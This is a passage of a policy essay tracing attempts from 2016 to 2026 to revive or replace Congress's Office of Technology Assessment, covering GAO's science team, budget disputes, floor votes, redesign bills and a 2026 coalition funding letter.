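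They called the choice between OTA and STAA "the wrong debate" and proposed a Congressional Futures Office instead. It would serve members and staff throughout Congress, for example by quickly analysing the technical side of draft bills. A joint committee drawn from the House and Senate science committees would choose the director but would not approve individual projects. The office would rely mainly on a worldwide network of outside experts and employ few specialists of its own. Kosar's design from the same month also relied on outside experts but included a modest specialist staff.

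Kosar's version is better on this point. Tudor and Warner themselves found that congressional staff often lack the time and knowledge to judge whether technical information is credible. An office with few specialists would have much the same problem when outside experts disagreed. Tudor and Warner's plan would help more members than OTA did, but it would need more in-house expertise than they wanted to pay for.

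Graves and Schuman proposed keeping STAA and adding a smaller version of OTA called the Technology Assessment Service. STAA would do most of OTA's old work, concentrating on federal research, purchases and programmes, where GAO's auditing experience is useful. The new service would study emerging technologies and the regulation of private companies. It would give more attention to ethics and market-based solutions, and its director could start some studies looking 10 or 20 years ahead. They suggested reserving board seats for leaders of the main science and technology committees and reducing the board's power to block reports. They also wanted Congress to consider giving STAA its own budget line and the right to hire its own staff.

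This was a change for Graves, who had proposed with Kosar in 2018 simply to bring OTA back. The new plan is more realistic, because GAO was unlikely to give up technology assessment and the Senate supported STAA. But the boundary between the two offices would be difficult to maintain. In 2019, for example, STAA was working on an assessment of AI in health care, a subject that involves both federal health spending and rules for private companies. Graves and Schuman accept that some subjects would not fit their division, and would have the agencies' directors settle those cases with whoever requested the study.

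### The threat to GAO's budget

STAA's future depends on GAO's total budget, which has become politically contested. The 2019 estimate of $15 million for 70 planned staff comes to about $214,000 each. At that rate, a team of 100 would cost about $21 million a year, not counting any pay rises since 2020. The increase requested in GAO's *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* implies that GAO received about $812 million for fiscal year 2026.

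In summer 2025 the House Appropriations Committee voted 34 to 28 for a legislative branch spending bill, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). The bill would have cut GAO's funding by 49 per cent, according to the *OTA* page of the Center for Study of Responsive Law, which campaigns for the office's return. In a letter reported by the news site MeriTalk, Gene Dodaro, then comptroller general, warned that GAO would immediately have to shed at least 2,200 people, or 63 per cent of its workforce, and that the cut would reverse Congress's own instruction to build up scientific expertise. The attempt failed, and the final spending law of November 2025 left GAO with $812 million.

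The House committee tried again to cut GAO's budget in May 2026, this time by 25 per cent. Heller (2026) reports in *Legislative Branch bill would hold off on GAO cuts* that Senate Republicans published a draft on 12 November that would instead give GAO the full $860 million it had requested. Congress has until 11 December to pass a budget or another temporary extension. Even the full request would leave GAO with the equivalent of 3,210 full-time staff, which GAO says is 10.2 per cent fewer than at the end of fiscal year 2024. That makes it harder for STAA to reach the 140 staff once envisaged. GAO has had no permanent head since Dodaro retired in 2025.

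The dispute is about federal spending. GAO has accused the Trump administration of breaking budget laws, and the White House budget office replies that GAO has no authority over it. House Republicans have also tried to stop GAO from suing over money the president withholds. STAA could therefore lose staff because of a dispute that doesn't involve it and has little to do with technology.

This is a stronger argument for a separate office than the 2018 comparison of what each agency does, which is partly out of date because STAA has grown. But Congress would fund a new OTA through the same spending bill as GAO, and the new office would be much smaller than GAO, which Congress cut in 1995 when it closed the original OTA.

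## The attempts to restore funding, 2016–2026

Mark Takano has been trying to reopen OTA through the legislative branch spending bill since 2016. That year the House rejected his amendment to give the office $2.5 million. It rejected the idea again on 26 July 2017, by 236 votes to 191, and on 8 June 2018, by 217 to 195. Supporters have since tried a committee bill, a redesign of the office and a coalition letter.

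### The Takano amendments

A member who wants to add money to a spending bill on the House floor generally has to take it from something else in the bill. Takano took it from the Architect of the Capitol, the office that maintains Congress's buildings. His 2018 amendment appears in the Congressional Record's *Energy and Water Development and Related Agencies Appropriations Act, 2019* (2018) because the House had combined the legislative branch and energy and water bills. He proposed giving OTA $2.5 million for salaries and expenses under the 1972 act and cutting the Architect's budget by $3,463,000. The cut was probably larger than the amount for OTA because House rules also limit how much a bill will spend within the year, and construction money is spent more slowly than money for salaries.

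The House debated the amendment at about 11 p.m. on 7 June, with five minutes for each side. Takano said that the cut would not affect any specific construction project. He also pointed to that spring's Senate hearings with Facebook, which he thought had shown how poorly many members understood social media and data security. Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat, said that OTA had advised Congress to make electronic health records work across different systems, and that following this advice would have saved billions of dollars and thousands of lives.

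Rodney Frelinghuysen, the New Jersey Republican who chaired the Appropriations Committee, was the only member to speak against the amendment. He said that Congress should study the need for an agency before re-creating it, and that after dozens of requests to fund OTA the committee had ordered such a study, which became the National Academy of Public Administration's study. He also said that "the GAO does most of what these gentlemen are seeking." Takano welcomed the study but called it only a first step.

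Frelinghuysen's two objections were hard to reconcile, since the study was meant to determine whether GAO was already meeting the need. His claim about GAO was also weaker than it would be today, because GAO had not yet launched STAA. But it is reasonable to ask for a study before creating an agency, and the request gave undecided Republicans a respectable reason to vote no. Money alone was probably not the obstacle, since Frelinghuysen accepted $500,000 more for the office that supports House employees and $250,000 more for a fellowship for wounded veterans the same night, though these sums were smaller and neither created an agency.

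The noes won the voice vote, but Takano demanded a recorded vote, which the House held the next morning. An amendment fails on a tie, so 12 members would have had to switch from no to yes for this one to pass, compared with 23 in 2017. The amendment would have lost by 217 to 210 even if all 15 absent members had supported it.

According to the Congressional Record, 15 Republicans voted for the amendment and six Democrats voted against it. The Republicans included Justin Amash, a libertarian, and Greg Walden, who chaired the House committee that had questioned Mark Zuckerberg in April. Even if all six Democrats had switched, Takano would have needed six more Republicans. OTA's defenders had won 48 Republican votes in 1995, more than three times as many. The comparison is a little unfair because the members of 1995 were defending an office they knew, but it suggests that the conservative case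 for OTA had persuaded few House Republicans.

### The $6 million of 2019

Democrats won the House in November 2018. Tim Ryan, an Ohio Democrat who had spoken for Takano's amendment, became chair of the subcommittee that writes the legislative branch spending bill. He could put money for OTA into the bill from the start, so supporters no longer had to win a separate vote on it or name an account to cut to fund it. The subcommittee's bill for fiscal year 2020 included $6 million for OTA.

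*Democrats may revive think tank that Gingrich killed* (Cahlink, 2019) described Republican appropriators as cautious rather than hostile. Jaime Herrera Beutler, the subcommittee's senior Republican, wanted to wait for the National Academy of Public Administration's study. She also complained about cost, saying "we keep adding, adding, adding" to government.

Newt Gingrich told Cahlink that OTA had been a bureaucracy made up largely of liberal Democrats and had given Congress "inadequate and often bad advice". He said any member could contact a Nobel Prize winner instead. A laureate can explain their own field, but members would still have to know whom to ask and to judge between experts who disagreed.

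Robert Walker, a Gingrich ally who had chaired the House science committee, made a better criticism. He worried less about the quality of OTA's reports than about their timing. He said that in the early 1990s OTA finished an energy report about six months after Congress had passed a sweeping energy bill, and that the report contained some better options than the new law. His example is a good argument for a faster office, but it also shows that OTA's analysis was worth having.

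Some of the old opposition had softened by then. Jerry Taylor had worked on plans to dismantle agencies like OTA as a young staff member at the Cato Institute, but now belonged to the coalition trying to revive it. He said conservatives had been "out gunning for it" because they disliked experts who disagreed with their sometimes "dodgy ideas". Taylor's recollection and Gingrich's complaint suggest that resentment of OTA's advice mattered more in 1995 than Graves and Schuman allow, although they were both speaking 24 years later.

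The Appropriations Committee approved the bill with the $6 million in it, but the full House never voted on it. Democratic leaders held the bill back in June 2019 because of an unrelated dispute over a cost-of-living rise for members. The final spending law for 2020, passed that December, included no money for the office. Takano, Beyer and colleagues (2025) seem to describe this episode in a letter asking appropriators for $6 million. They recall that an earlier proposal passed "committee by voice vote" but was left out of the final law.

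The House bill with $6 million for OTA was the closest the office has come to getting money since 1995. The House never voted on the bill, so nobody knows whether the new majority would have kept the $6 million if Republicans had tried to remove it. Republicans still controlled the Senate, which was backing GAO's new team instead.

### The select committee and the redesigned office

In January 2019 the House created the Select Committee on the Modernization of Congress to recommend ways to make Congress work better. The committee had six members from each party and needed a two-thirds vote to adopt a recommendation, so each recommendation required at least two votes from each party. During its first two years it recommended re-establishing OTA in an improved and restructured form.

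The committee's recommendation is stronger evidence of agreement between the parties than the 2018 vote, but it came from a small group with an interest in reform. The committee could not write legislation or spend money, so its recommendation put no pressure on the appropriators. Takano, Foster and colleagues (2023) cited the committee's final reports when they wrote to the House subcommittee on modernization about GAO and Congress's scientific resources.

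Meanwhile, Takano and his allies drafted a bill to restructure the office. AIP, a federation of physics societies, summarises the 2019 version in *Office of Technology Assessment Improvement and Enhancement Act*. The bill would have renamed OTA the Congressional Office of Technology, put more emphasis on quick assessments and required the office to avoid duplicating the work of GAO and CRS. Any member of Congress could have requested a study, and the office would have had to publish all its final assessments. Outside experts would have joined the staff for limited periods.

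Letting every member request studies was the most important change. It would have given several hundred more members a reason to defend the office, but it would also have brought in far more requests than the old OTA received.

Schuman and Graves (2019) supported the bill and urged the Committee on House Administration, which was responsible for the bill, to hold new hearings once the National Academy of Public Administration finished its study. The bill did not advance. A group of Democrats reintroduced it in July 2023, according to Rep. Bill Foster's *Reps. Foster, Takano, Casten, Beyer, and Sen. Luján Lead Effort to Modernize* (2023), but it stalled again.

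Takano also kept asking for funding. In April 2024, he pointed out to appropriators that Congress had strengthened existing agencies since the Academy's report but had not created the advisory office it proposed (Takano, 2024). He asked the subcommittee to fund OTA or at least commission a follow-up study. The request for another study is a little awkward, because the first had given opponents a reason to wait, but a new one could compare STAA directly with a revived OTA.

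### The bill of October 2026

On 29 October 2026 Takano introduced H.R. 10946, the Congressional Office of Technology Improvement and Enhancement Act, with the Democrats Don Beyer, Sean Casten and Bill Foster and the Republican Jay Obernolte as co-sponsors. In a statement included in Rep. Don Beyer's *Reps. Takano, Beyer, Casten, Foster, and Obernolte Lead Bipartisan Coalition to Create* (2026), Casten wrote that he was confident about judging energy technologies but could not claim the same expertise on cybersecurity or on gene drives, which spread a chosen gene through a wild population. This is more believable than the claim that members of Congress know nothing about technology, and it explains why even a well-informed member might use the office.

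*Another bipartisan push to reboot Congress' tech expertise office is underway* (Will, 2026) describes the bill's main provisions. The office would have to answer questions within two weeks and coordinate with GAO and CRS to avoid duplicating their work. It would also report on important trends in science and technology. Its staff could include scientists and engineers on leave from universities, companies or research groups, for up to a year each.

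The two-week deadline addresses Walker's complaint about late reports, but meeting it could leave the office little time for other work. If each of the 535 members asked two questions a year, the office would receive about 20 a week and have about 40 open at any time. The $20 million supporters are now requesting would pay for only about 64 permanent staff, and quick answers could occupy many of them. The Federation of American Scientists' *FAS Supports the Congressional Office of Technology Improvement and Enhancement Act* says the office would also offer deeper, long-term assessments. To do that, it would probably need a separate team that did not have to answer members' questions.

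Visiting experts would help with the quick answers because they would bring knowledge that a small permanent staff could not keep up to date. They would be less useful for long studies, since they might leave before the end. Visitors from companies would also bring back the conflicts of interest that the office is supposed to help Congress avoid. An engineer on leave from an AI company could explain its systems better than almost anyone in Congress, but would have a stake in how they were regulated.

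The Federation also argues that GAO mainly evaluates existing programmes. That is true of GAO as a whole but underrates STAA. In the same statement, the Federation's Erica Goldman makes the stronger point that involving both parties in running the office would help build trust in its evidence.

The bill does not set a funding level for the office, and without an appropriation the redesigned office still could not hire anyone. Its sponsors introduced the bill about two months before the end of the Congress and will have to reintroduce it in January if it has not passed.

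Other designs are competing for support. The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology's *Tech CONNECT Act fact sheet* (2026) proposes a bill to create an Office of the Congressional Science and Technology Advisor, a central, nonpartisan source of scientific help for members and committees. Congress set up the commission to study biotechnology and national security, and that focus may make its plan more attractive to members who associate OTA with the old fight over missile defence. But one early sceptic, Grant Tudor, has moved towards OTA. In 2019 he dismissed the choice between OTA and STAA as the wrong debate. His *It's Time to Bring Back Congress's Nerd Squad* (2026), published in The New Republic three weeks before Takano introduced his bill, argued for reviving OTA and presented AI as the reason to act now.

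### The letter and the December deadline

On 19 November 2026 a group of organisations and individuals asked the leaders of both chambers for $20 million to restart OTA. This is eight times the sum in Takano's amendments and more than three times the $6 million members had been requesting. R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter* (2026) says the money would pay for an office and its first staff. The signatories include Kosar; Zach Graves, who now runs the Foundation for American Innovation; Daniel Schuman of the American Governance Institute; and the computer scientist Edward Felten.

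The letter's main argument is that Congress faces decisions about AI that depend on disputed technical facts. Before deciding whether to override state AI laws or restrict chip exports, for example, it needs to know whether safety tests are reliable and whether buyers can evade the restrictions. The signatories disagree about how to govern such technologies, but they agree that Congress should have its own experts to check what companies and federal agencies tell it.

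They call the redesign in H.R. 10946 important but do not want to delay funding until it becomes law. They suggest that Congress restart OTA under the 1972 act, work on the new law at the same time, and ask the office to recommend how to update its powers. This would be faster, but the office would reopen under the old rules on requests and board appointments, just when it needed to win both parties' trust.

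The letter identifies 11 December, when temporary government funding expires, as the first opportunity. Heller reports that appropriators hope to finish some of the twelve annual spending bills by then and push the rest into the next Congress with another temporary extension. An extension normally continues existing funding, and OTA's is zero, so negotiators would have to write a special exception. If they finish the legislative branch bill instead, OTA will compete with much larger requests. Senate Republicans' draft, which totals about $5.3 billion, gives the Capitol Police $83 million more than last year, but less than the force requested as threats against members rise. The Architect of the Capitol, whose budget Takano tried to cut in 2018, has asked for $1.6 billion to begin major renovations. Heller's account of the draft mentions no money for OTA.

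Supporters' prospects should improve in January, when Democrats take control of both chambers. Most of the votes for OTA in 2018 came from Democrats, including Hakeem Jeffries, who now leads the party in the House. Mike Johnson, the current Speaker, voted no. Senator Patty Murray, the senior Democrat on the Senate Appropriations Committee, has complained that the draft bill spends too little on helping Congress oversee the executive branch.

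But a Democratic majority might not restart OTA. Democrats controlled the House from 2019 to 2023, and the Senate and the presidency for the last two of those years, without doing so. They also have other priorities in science policy. In FedScoop's *House Democrats plot to make Trump’s science cuts ‘more difficult’* (2026), Zoe Lofgren, the expected leader of the House science committee, said the committee had "a lot to cover" because of the administration's cuts to research. Lofgren voted for Takano's amendment in 2018, but her committee does not control the legislative branch budget.

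### Kosar's part

Kosar contributed mainly arguments to these attempts. He and Graves published their paper in 2018, two years after Takano's first amendment. He wrote his Cato Unbound essays in June 2019, after House Democrats had proposed the $6 million. In November 2026, he signed the coalition letter. Members of Congress wrote the amendments and bills, while Graves and Schuman campaigned publicly for the 2019 redesign. Schuman and Graves recommended Kosar's paper in their list of resources on scientific advice for Congress.

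Of the three votes, only the one in 2018 could show whether the paper influenced the House. The amendment received four more votes than in 2017, and the margin of defeat fell from 45 to 22, partly because fewer members voted. The Facebook hearings also took place between the two votes, and Takano mentioned them twice in the debate. He said that people "on both sides of the aisle", along with think tanks, had noticed that Congress needed to do its own analysis, which may allude to R Street's work. But nobody in the debate named Kosar or credited him with changing a vote.
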